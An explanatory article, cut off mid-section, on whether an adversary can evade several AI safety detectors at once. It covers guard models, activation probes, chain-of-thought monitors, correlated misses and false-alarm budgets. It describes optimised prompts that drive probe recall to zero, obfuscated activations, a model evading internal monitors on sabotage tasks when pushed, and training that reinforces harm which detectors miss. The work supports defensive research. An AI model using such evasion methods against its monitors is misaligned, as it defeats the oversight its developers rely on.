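# Can several AI safety detectors be evaded at once?

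## What does it mean to evade several detectors at once?

Developers train large language models to decline dangerous requests, but in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training too fragile to be the only protection. Companies therefore also use detectors, which are automatic tests that flag a prompt, an answer, an internal state of the model or an action as unsafe. An action here is something the model does through connected tools, such as running a command on a computer. Several detectors that run together form a stack, and usually one alarm is enough to block a request or stop a task.

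OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered system that the company uses to monitor its own models during training and testing. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors.

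Combining detectors is appealing because one may catch what another misses. It is harder to say whether this still holds when an adversary knows the detectors and tries to evade all of them. The answer depends first on what each detector takes as input.

### Prompts, answers, reasoning and actions

The simplest detectors read the prompt before the model responds. This saves computation because a blocked prompt never reaches the model, as *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out. But the same malicious prompt can lead to a harmful exchange with one model and a harmless one with another, so *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labels the prompt and the exchange separately.

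Other detectors check the answer, usually together with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) adopted this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after finding that some answers look harmless until you know the question. Their "exchange classifier" evaluates each part of an answer in the context of the whole conversation, while the model is still generating it.

Many text detectors are guard models, which are separate language models that classify prompts and answers against a safety policy. Developers build them by further training an existing language model on a large set of texts with labels such as safe and unsafe. Some guards apply a fixed list of forbidden categories, and others receive a written policy along with the text. Even when a guard receives a policy, the policy may have little effect on its verdict. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu,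 Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, and found that its verdict barely changed when they replaced the clause with its permissive counterpart.

Developers add behavioural monitors to models that take actions. These monitors read what a model says or does. Some read only actions, such as commands and file changes. Others also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads this text, with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions.

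How much a monitor detects depends a good deal on which text it reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models given misleading hints and found that a monitor reading only the final answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that action-only monitors detected much less than monitors with access to the reasoning. In several examples, the final answer omitted an explanation that appeared in the reasoning.

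### From activations to an alarm

The remaining detectors use activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The most common is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from those numbers.

Kramár and colleagues set out the procedure for Google's Gemini models. The developer collects prompts with the labels harmful and harmless, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one of the middle layers. Each token yields a long list of numbers. A linear probe holds one weight for every position in that list; it multiplies, adds up, and averages over the tokens:

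score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b

Here xⱼ is the list for token j, n is the number of tokens, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. The developer then uses separate examples to pick a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above it. More elaborate probes replace the average with a maximum, because one harmful passage barely changes the average over a long document.

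Probes need little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion. Probes can also work with little harmful data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes on spam and honesty tasks. They found that with only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples generally worked better than keeping the classes balanced.

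Setting the threshold requires separate data. If a developer sets it at the highest score among n harmless examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 59, the minimum that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives for a 5% limit on false alarms. By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 299 examples. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that an ordinary update to the underlying model can shift the false-alarm rate at the old threshold, even though the probe ranks prompts almost as well as before.

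An anomaly detector needs no harmful examples at all. It flags activations or inputs unlike those of normal use. In one version that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested, the developer records activations on trusted data and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how the numbers vary together. The score of a new activation a is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data:

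D(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

This kind of detector gives more weight to departures from normal activations in directions where those activations hardly vary. It might catch a kind of harm nobody has labelled yet. But it measures how unusual activations are, not whether they are harmful, so a strange but innocent request can set it off, and it will miss harm that leaves ordinary-looking activations. Johnston and colleagues found that such detectors discriminated well on some tasks, but none worked across all their models and tasks.

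An ordinary model's weights and full input determine its activations, so a monitor with the full input could in principle do at least as well without the activations, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* proves. A probe can still help, because a pattern that a guard model would struggle to extract from the text may be easier to detect in the activations. A monitor that sees only part of the text can also gain new information from the activations.

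### Counting catches, false alarms and breaches

If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, its false-positive rate is 1%. If it also flags 80 of 100 harmful requests, its recall, the share of unsafe cases it catches, is 80%. Lowering the probe's threshold would raise both figures, so researchers often report recall at a 1% false-positive rate (here, 80%).

Suppose the model declines eight of the 20 harmful requests that get past the probe and answers the other 12. The breach rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result despite the safeguards, is then 12 out of 100, or 12%, rather than 20%. If every alarm blocks a request, the 10 false positives become false refusals, which are harmless requests that go unanswered. With a second detector that has the same false-positive rate, between 10 and 20 harmless requests would be blocked, depending on how many both detectors flag.

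Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in this example. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same probe would raise about 125 false alarms for every true one, so production systems run at much stricter settings. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

### A person who searches and a model under training

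OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for the GPT-6 Astra model, distinguishes severe harm caused by malicious users from severe harm caused by the model's own unauthorised actions. Malicious users and the model can both evade detectors, but they do so in different ways.

A person trying to evade the detectors searches for inputs that get past them. The model's weights stay fixed, so the person can influence its activations only through the prompt. Their main advantage is being able to keep trying. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success, unless the operator notices the failures and closes the account.

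Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and cutting the reward whenever a detector fires. Training then strengthens whatever earned reward without setting off the detector. That may be good behaviour or bad behaviour that the detector misses, since both earn the same reward. This can happen without the model planning or intending it. Because training changes the model's weights, it can change the answers, the reasoning and the activations together.

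The reasoning text may become less reliable even when no one trains on it directly. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both reasoning and answers, so pressure to make the answers look good can also make the reasoning look good. Activations may become unreliable too. Researchers call them obfuscated when they look harmless to a detector although the model is producing what the detector should catch. Either adversary might cause this, the person through the prompt and training through the weights.

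According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers pushed it to do so. This shows what the model can do when instructed, but is little evidence of how often it would try unprompted. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

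### What the adversary knows

An adversary may know nothing about the detectors, may learn only whether any detector blocked each attempt, or may know the detectors fully, including their weights and thresholds. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), covers the first two cases with the term "black-box", which describes an attacker who has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit queries. A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the system, and "gray-box" attackers fall in between.

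Few outsiders will ever have a company's detector weights, but NIST still studies this white-box case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. Users more commonly learn about a detector through its verdicts. This evidence is noisy, since a refusal may come from the detector or from the model itself. A model under training can be in either position. Training receives only verdicts if the detector just lowers the reward, but it can use the detector's full internal workings if the developer differentiates through the detector to update the model.

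An adaptive adversary adjusts its attempts to the detectors in place. Recall on a fixed collection of harmful prompts is weak evidence of how well detectors will catch such an adversary. Kramár and colleagues built probes that performed about as well as language-model classifiers that need far more compute, but they state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

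### One attempt, every detector

Joint evasion means that a single attempt achieves the unwanted result and no detector in place fires on it. Both halves of the definition exclude things that look like success. Consider three attempts against a guard model and a probe, with each detector's response and the answer the model would give if nothing blocked it:

| Attempt | Guard model | Probe | Model's answer |
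|---|---|---|---|
| A | silent | alarm | harmful |
| B | alarm | silent | harmful |
| C | silent | silent | vague and useless |

Attempt A evades the guard model and attempt B evades the probe, so someone who tested the two detectors separately would correctly report that each can be evaded. But the stack blocks both A and B, and C gets no useful answer, so the table contains no joint evasion. The adversary would need a fourth attempt that triggers neither detector, like C, and still gets a harmful answer, like A or B, and the existence of A and B does not show that such an attempt exists.

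Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), who measured a stack of seven safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, say that the idea of evading several detectors at once confuses three separate quantities. The first is whether an adversary can get the same harmful request past each detector when allowed to reword it for each one. The second is whether two detectors miss the same wording. The third is the number of breaches when the assembled stack is attacked. They argue that none of these can substitute for another, because a prompt that evades one detector may fail against the next, and some safeguards alter the prompt before later ones receive it.

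Even when two detectors are tested on the same inputs, their individual miss rates don't determine how often both miss. If a guard model and a probe each miss 20 of 100 harmful requests, the number that both miss can be anything from 0 to 20. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 4. The actual number depends on their co-failure correlation, which measures how strongly two detectors' misses coincide.

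To evade a cascade, an attacker has to evade only the detectors that actually run. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. The probe alone decides the rest. A cascade with two detectors can therefore be weaker than two detectors that both examine everything.

### Different blind spots, or one larger target?

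Different methods may have different blind spots. A guard model learns from text and a probe from activations, so wording that misleads one should often fail against the other. Cunningham and colleagues found some direct support for this when they compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. The scores of a probe and a guard-type classifier agreed less than those of two guard-type classifiers, and combining the probe and classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. But the exchanges had already been collected, and none of the people who wrote them was trying to evade this particular pair.

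The rival expectation is that a known set of detectors is just one larger target. If each detector i has a score sᵢ and a threshold τᵢ, the stack raises an alarm exactly when the largest of the differences sᵢ − τᵢ is above zero. The stack is therefore formally a single detector with a more complicated score, and an adversary who knows every part of it has one problem to solve instead of several. The parts may also share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that all the members of their stack operate around the same model, so an input that pushes the model out of its usual safe behaviour may disrupt several of them together. Sadhu and colleagues found a shared weakness in practice, since deleting or replacing the governing rule left accuracy unchanged for every guard model and probe they tested. Johnston and colleagues also found that tasks easy for one anomaly detector were typically easy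 for the others.

Neither expectation follows from the definitions. An extra detector that leaves the prompt and the model untouched can't make joint evasion easier, because it can only reduce the set of attempts that pass. It might remove almost all of them, or only some that the adversary did not need. If blind spots really differ between types of detector, a fully informed adversary should find a probe plus a guard model much harder to beat than two guard models of equal strength. If the stack is just a larger target, the two pairs should be about equally hard to beat.

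## When should adding a different detector help?

A second detector is useful if it catches harmful inputs that the existing one misses. Suppose a guard model misses a share p₁ of harmful inputs, a probe misses a share p₂, and both examine exactly the same inputs. Let M₁ be 1 when the guard misses an input and 0 when it catches it, and let M₂ record the same for the probe. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

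joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + cov(M₁, M₂)

A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Substituting it gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use for two safeguards on a shared input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both detectors miss 10% of harmful inputs, the pair's miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The pair misses 1% if the misses are independent and 6.4% if ρ = 0.6. Adding the probe therefore removes 90% of the guard's misses in the independent case but only 36% when ρ = 0.6, although the probe's own miss rate is the same.

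The correlation can also be negative. At ρ = −0.11, the two detectors in this example never both miss. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reject independence as the ideal because the best result would be for one component to succeed wherever the other fails.

The two best detectors may not make the best pair. Suppose a developer has a guard that misses 10% and can add either a second guard that also misses 10% or a probe that misses 20%. The second guard's misses correlate with the first guard's at ρ = 0.6, while the probe's correlate at only ρ = 0.1. Adding the probe lowers the miss rate to 3.2%, compared with 6.4% for adding the second guard.

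Comparing correlations requires some care because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, ρ can reach 1 only when both miss rates are equal. If a guard misses 10% and a probe misses 30%, ρ can't exceed about 0.51, even if the probe misses every input that the guard misses.

### Why separately built detectors miss the same inputs

Much of the theory comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. This was expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with the method again. The method originally appealed to people because they assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

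*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

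Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

Versions from different universities failed on the same tests, so the overlap did not come from students at one university learning the same bad habits. One version from Irvine failed 97 tests, and one from Virginia also failed 94 of those. Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees.

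The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But Knight and Leveson never claimed that extra versions are useless. According to Littlewood and Strigini, systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. *Modeling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), also finds clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on its size.

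Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why keeping the teams apart is not enough. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is then

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from input to input. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors never met.

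The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, perhaps because it resembles ordinary technical work. Two guard models, built separately by the same method, each miss 80% of these hard requests and 2.2% of the rest, so each misses about 10% overall. Together they miss 64% of the hard requests and almost none of the others, or about 6.4% of all requests. This matches the earlier figure for ρ = 0.6, and the guards' errors are correlated only because the same requests are hard for both.

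Adding more guards of this kind lowers the miss rate slowly. By the same calculation, five of them would miss about 3.3% of harmful requests and ten would miss about 1.1%. If their misses were independent, five would miss one in 100,000 and ten would miss one in ten billion.

### Making the hard cases different

Eckhardt and Lee's model has a single measure of difficulty because all versions come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and Littlewood and Strigini give the resulting formula for two intrusion detectors, programs that look for hostile activity on a computer network:

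joint miss rate = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates of the two detectors. The covariance replaces the variance in the earlier formula and, unlike a variance, can be negative.

Suppose a probe replaces one of the two guards. It misses 80% of a different tenth of the requests and 2.2% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is also about 10%. Because the probe is strong where the guard is weak, the pair misses only about 0.4% of requests, compared with 6.4% for the two guards and the 1% expected if the detectors missed requests independently.

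In theory, adding a different detector should help when it catches inputs that the first one tends to miss. Two detectors that work very differently may still tend to miss the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of seeking diversity. Designers can develop the components separately, for instance with different teams, though any remaining shared influence tends to make the components fail together. They can also force the components to differ by requiring different algorithms. Or, if they know where one component is weak, they can choose another that is strong there. A developer who adds a probe to a guard model has forced a difference in method, but doesn't yet know whether the probe is strong where the guard model is weak.

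To find out, the developer can measure each detector's miss rate separately for each category of attack. Littlewood and Strigini show that the joint miss rate can't exceed a weighted average of the lower of the two miss rates in each category, where the weights are the categories' shares of attacks. In the example with the guard and the probe, this limit is 2.2%, however correlated their misses are within each category. For the two similar guards, the limit is about 10%, so the category figures don't guarantee any improvement over one guard. Overall miss rates wouldn't show this difference, because each detector misses about 10% of all attacks.

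Diversity may also shrink after deployment. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make individual versions more reliable but less diverse. The same could happen to detectors if a developer keeps retraining all of them on the same past attacks. Each would get better at catching those attacks, but the attacks they still miss might overlap more.

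With three or more detectors, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss. If three detectors each miss 10% of harmful inputs and every pair is independent, each pair misses 1% of those inputs together. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from 0% to 1%. It would be 0.1% if all three were fully independent.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity for ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that together produce one decision. The measures included ρ and the "double-fault" measure, which is the share of cases that two classifiers both get wrong. In simulations where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent, every measure closely tracked the benefit of combining them. But in 14,700 teams of three classifiers built on real breast-cancer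 data, the rank correlation between diversity and the improvement over the best member was at most 0.47 (1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly). Kuncheva and Whitaker judged the measures to have no useful predictive value.

Their ensembles mostly combined outputs by voting or averaging, so the result doesn't apply directly to a stack in which one alarm is enough to flag an input. For two detectors under that rule, the double-fault measure on harmful inputs is the joint miss rate. For a larger stack, it is safer to count the harmful inputs that every detector misses than to infer that number from a diversity score.

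### The false-alarm budget

An extra detector can also flag harmless requests. If seven independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, at least one of them will flag about 6.8% (1 − 0.99⁷).

To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, a developer has to make each detector stricter about when it raises an alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the standard corrections. If k detectors are independent and the total rate is α, each can have a false-alarm rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), which is about 0.14% for seven detectors and a total of 1%. If the developer doesn't know how the alarms coincide, the safe choice is α/k, which is also about 0.14% here.

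On harmless traffic, it helps if detectors' false alarms overlap. If each of the seven detectors flagged 1% of harmless requests, together they would flag 1% if they all flagged the same requests and 7% if their alarms never overlapped. The ideal detector to add would catch harmful requests that the existing one misses, but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones.

Stricter thresholds reduce recall, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. As an illustration, suppose that harmless and harmful scores follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-positive rate. At 0.14% the same detector catches only about 73%. If two such detectors share the 1% budget, each can run at about 0.5% and catches about 85%. The joint-miss formula then gives the following results, assuming that their false alarms are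 independent:

| Detectors within a total false-positive rate of 1% | Harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 2.3% |
| Two, ρ = 0.3 | 6.1% |
| Two, ρ = 0.6 | 10% |

At ρ = 0.6 the second detector brings no improvement. It still catches some inputs that the other misses, but the stricter thresholds lose as many detections as it adds. The break-even point depends on the assumed curves, and if the false alarms overlap too, the developer can relax the thresholds a little and keep some of the benefit. Each added detector also has other drawbacks that Littlewood and Strigini list, such as the maintenance and computation it requires.

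The budget will also be wrong if the traffic used to set the thresholds differs from real traffic. Leong tested a monitor that detects changes in a safety classifier's scores, and without recalibration its false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on a production system's mixed traffic. Measuring each detector separately may also be misleading, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found more false refusals in their combined stack than the detectors' individual rates implied.

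### When an extra detector cannot increase misses

If the thresholds stay fixed, an added detector can't make the stack miss more of a given set of inputs. Let S₁ be the set of inputs on which the guard raises no alarm, and S₂ the corresponding set for the probe. When any alarm blocks, only inputs in both sets get through:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ⊆ S₁

Every input that passes both the guard and the probe would also have passed the guard alone. This is true whatever the correlation, even when an adversary picks the inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the size of the improvement as p₁ multiplied by the share of the guard's misses that the probe catches. A positive correlation makes the improvement smaller, but the improvement disappears only if the probe catches none of the guard's misses.

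The argument holds only if thresholds are fixed, any alarm triggers a block, and the added detector leaves the inputs unchanged. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer makes every threshold stricter to stay within a limit on false alarms, as the table above illustrates.

Under other rules for combining detectors, adding one can also increase misses. Eckhardt and Lee showed that under majority voting, extra software versions can increase failures if some inputs defeat more than half of all versions. The same can happen in a cascade, where a probe selects which exchanges a guard model sees and the guard makes the final decision. A harmful exchange gets through if either misses it. If each misses 10% independently, the cascade misses 19%, compared with 10% for the guard alone. Developers can limit the extra misses by making the probe very sensitive, so that it sends the guard far more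 exchanges than the guard will block, as in the production system of Cunningham and colleagues.

Real stacks may also contain safeguards that change the input. The seven-member stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied includes a system prompt, a fixed instruction to the model, that encourages refusal. Another member makes several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, runs the model on each copy, and takes a vote. A probe that comes after such a safeguard could miss a request that it would have flagged in the original wording. In that case, the added safeguard has changed S₂, so the stack may let through something it blocked before.

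### An adversary chooses the inputs

Averages such as p₁, p₂ and ρ describe detectors on a particular mixture of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assume that this mixture is fixed and that each input arrives independently of the previous ones. The assumption is easier to see in the formula for two intrusion detectors when Littlewood and Strigini write it out in full:

joint miss rate = Σₓ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

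P(x) is the probability that attack x occurs. Nature and the equipment determine P(x) for a program reading radar data, but attackers control it for a detector, as Littlewood and Strigini remark in passing. An adversary who finds an attack that both detectors are likely to miss can send it every time, and the average over all other attacks then no longer matters.

Suppose a guard and a probe each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, but only one prompt gets past both. Their joint miss rate is 0.1%, and their co-failure correlation (ρ) is −0.1, lower than the zero expected if their misses were independent. But if the shared miss also gets a harmful answer from the model, an adversary who finds it needs no other and can reuse it until the developer notices and fixes the gap. A pair with the same individual miss rates and ρ = 0.6 would share 64 misses, giving an adversary more chances to find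 one.

The average correlation matters less here than whether an attacker can evade all the detectors at once, and how much effort that takes. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research on combined classifiers, which found that an attacker who targets a property shared by all the classifiers can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the defender is still uncertain about who will attack, when, and with what knowledge. They add that this uncertainty varies a great deal. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data for forecasting, while a single attack by a hostile government produces almost none. Average miss rates are therefore informative about the many people who try once and give up, but much less informative about a determined adversary who can search for an attack that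 all the detectors miss.

### The cost of finding a common gap

In the simplest kind of search, the adversary guesses blindly and learns nothing from failures. Suppose each of two detectors misses one attempt in 1,000, independently of the other. Then one attempt in 1,000,000 passes both, so the adversary needs a million attempts on average instead of a thousand. Some attempts that pass both would still get no useful answer, so the adversary would need even more attempts to get one. A detector with a different blind spot can therefore be very valuable even when some attempts evade both detectors.

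At such low pass rates, however, a small correlation makes a large difference:

| Co-failure correlation | Average number of blind attempts needed to pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 91,000 |
| 0.6 | about 1,670 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most tests, removes over 90% of the protection. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in some experiments on diverse software, where the covariance was far larger than the product of the individual failure rates.

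The effort multiplies because the same attempt has to get past both detectors. Littlewood and Strigini describe a different case, in which an attacker breaks into several servers by guessing a password for each. The effort only adds up in that case, because each server stays compromised while the attacker works on the next. If all the servers share a defect, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one.

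Feedback can bring two detectors closer to the additive case, because an adversary who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt instead of starting again. In the extreme, the adversary could learn to pass the guard and then keep passing it while working on the probe. In this example, that would take about 2,000 attempts rather than a million. How much feedback helps depends on what the detectors reveal, which developers can partly control, and on whether changes that get past one detector set off the other.

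Testing can't easily establish that a shared gap is as rare as independence implies. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failure rates must be extremely low, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million attempts gets past both of two detectors, a tester would need about three million random attempts with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to attempts drawn in the same way, and an adversary can draw them differently.

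## How well do detectors that read activations hold up against optimised inputs?

Users can change activations only indirectly, so a probe is a promising partner for a guard model, provided it still works on optimised inputs. These are prompts that an automated search has repeatedly adjusted to produce a particular result.

### Why harm might leave an internal trace

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) argues for monitoring activations because a language model computes its answer before it outputs any of it. An adversary can disguise the wording of a request, but the model must still identify the subject of the request to give a useful answer. The activations should therefore contain some trace of the harmful subject, which a detector could find before the model writes anything.

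Models seem to recognise harmful requests, at least plain ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three open models directly whether prompts were safe. Each model classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in two collections of harmful prompts, and at least 99.8% in two collections of harmless ones.

However, a trace protects against an adversary only if the model cannot give a harmful answer without producing it. Nobody can evade a probe if, at the layer it reads, it flags every activation that a prompt can produce and that leads to a harmful answer. If the model can reach harmful answers from many regions of activations, the adversary needs only one region that the probe doesn't flag.

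A linear probe is vulnerable to optimised inputs because it reads only one weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in an activation, while later layers use those numbers in many other combinations. If an activation changes from x to x + v, the probe's score at that token changes by w·v, where w is the vector of the probe's weights. When w·v is strongly negative but later layers barely respond to v, the model gives much the same answer and the probe may no longer flag it. Ordinary training doesn't rule this out, because its harmful examples come from plain prompts that weren't optimised to evade the probe.

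Small changes of this kind also happen by accident. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors shift the activations that probes read, although the model's understanding of the request stays largely the same. The shift is large at the mistyped token and fades quickly over the following ones. For probes that read a single position, reading a later one closed 95% of the resulting performance gap, but an adversary can look for changes that don't fade.

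Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimised attacks could cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still getting harmful answers from the model 90% of the time. Prompts could therefore lead the model to harmful answers through activations that those probes did not flag. Some probe designs were more robust, and evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

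### Two probes on one model

Two of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested are linear probes. One reads a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and the other reads an early layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model because correlated failures are impossible to measure when the safeguards hardly ever fail.

They compared the probes' scores on harmful prompts and on matching harmless ones from the same benchmark, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They also ran a search, with access to each probe and its threshold, three times for each of 100 harmful requests.

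| | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Optimised prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, general instructions | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, same benchmark | 26% | 7% |

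The middle-layer probe detects harm well on plain prompts but blocked none of the optimised ones. The optimised prompts scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain versions, and the highest-scoring one reached only −10.5, below the probe's threshold of −5.2. Evading the probe barely reduced how often the adversary obtained a harmful answer, from 74% of attempts with no safeguard to 73% with the probe in place.

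A threshold low enough to catch any of the optimised prompts would have flagged at least 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, because the probe already flagged that many at the threshold Alotaibi and Ahmed used. They had set it to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. If a developer raised the threshold until only 1% of the benchmark's harmless prompts were flagged, the probe might catch far fewer than the 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts it caught at the original setting.

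The early-layer probe's failure on the optimised requests is weak evidence about whether an adversary can hide harm from a probe. The probe had missed 79 of the 100 harmful requests before anyone optimised them. It also separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as substantially a topic detector.

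### Blocked prompts that would have failed anyway

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, using newly trained probes. The middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 optimised prompts. We can't conclude from this result alone that probes hold up better on models with stronger safety training.

Alotaibi and Ahmed reject that conclusion because their search returned a blocked prompt only when it had found none that passed the probe. The 48 are therefore requests for which the search ran out of budget. By design, the probe blocked none of the 52 evading prompts that the search found.

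The search could have run out of budget because the probe was hard to evade or because the model was hard to attack anyway. The results without safeguards suggest that the model was hard to attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Llama-2 with no safeguard, only one of those 48 requests produced a harmful answer, so the probe may have prevented one breach rather than 48. The search also came very close to its target on Vicuna but stayed far from it on Llama-2.

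On Llama-2, about 30% of attempts overall succeeded with the middle-layer probe in place, compared with about 15% without any safeguard. The probe probably didn't help the adversary. Each search against a safeguard had more time in total because it continued from the finished prompts of the search without safeguards.

A larger comparison on the same model avoids this problem by testing identical prompts with and without the probe. The probe blocked 514 (64%) of 800 optimised prompts collected from all the searches. But the pattern of harmful answers was almost the same as without it (correlation 0.965). Most of the blocked prompts would not have worked anyway, so the probe gave little protection.

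### Evaded or uninformative?

An adversary has evaded a detector only if the detector would have caught the plain version of the same request. If it would have missed that version too, the detector was uninformative, and its failure to flag an attack is weak evidence about whether harm leaves an unavoidable trace. Developers may be able to improve an uninformative detector with better training data or by reading a different part of the model, but these changes may not help much if an adversary can remove whatever signal the detector uses.

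Mosafer's monitor illustrates the difficulty. It tries to read which words the model is poised to say. The Jacobian J of a layer is a matrix that describes how small changes in that layer's activations affect the activations at the final layer. A second matrix, U, turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Together they translate an activation h from an earlier layer:

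token scores = U J h

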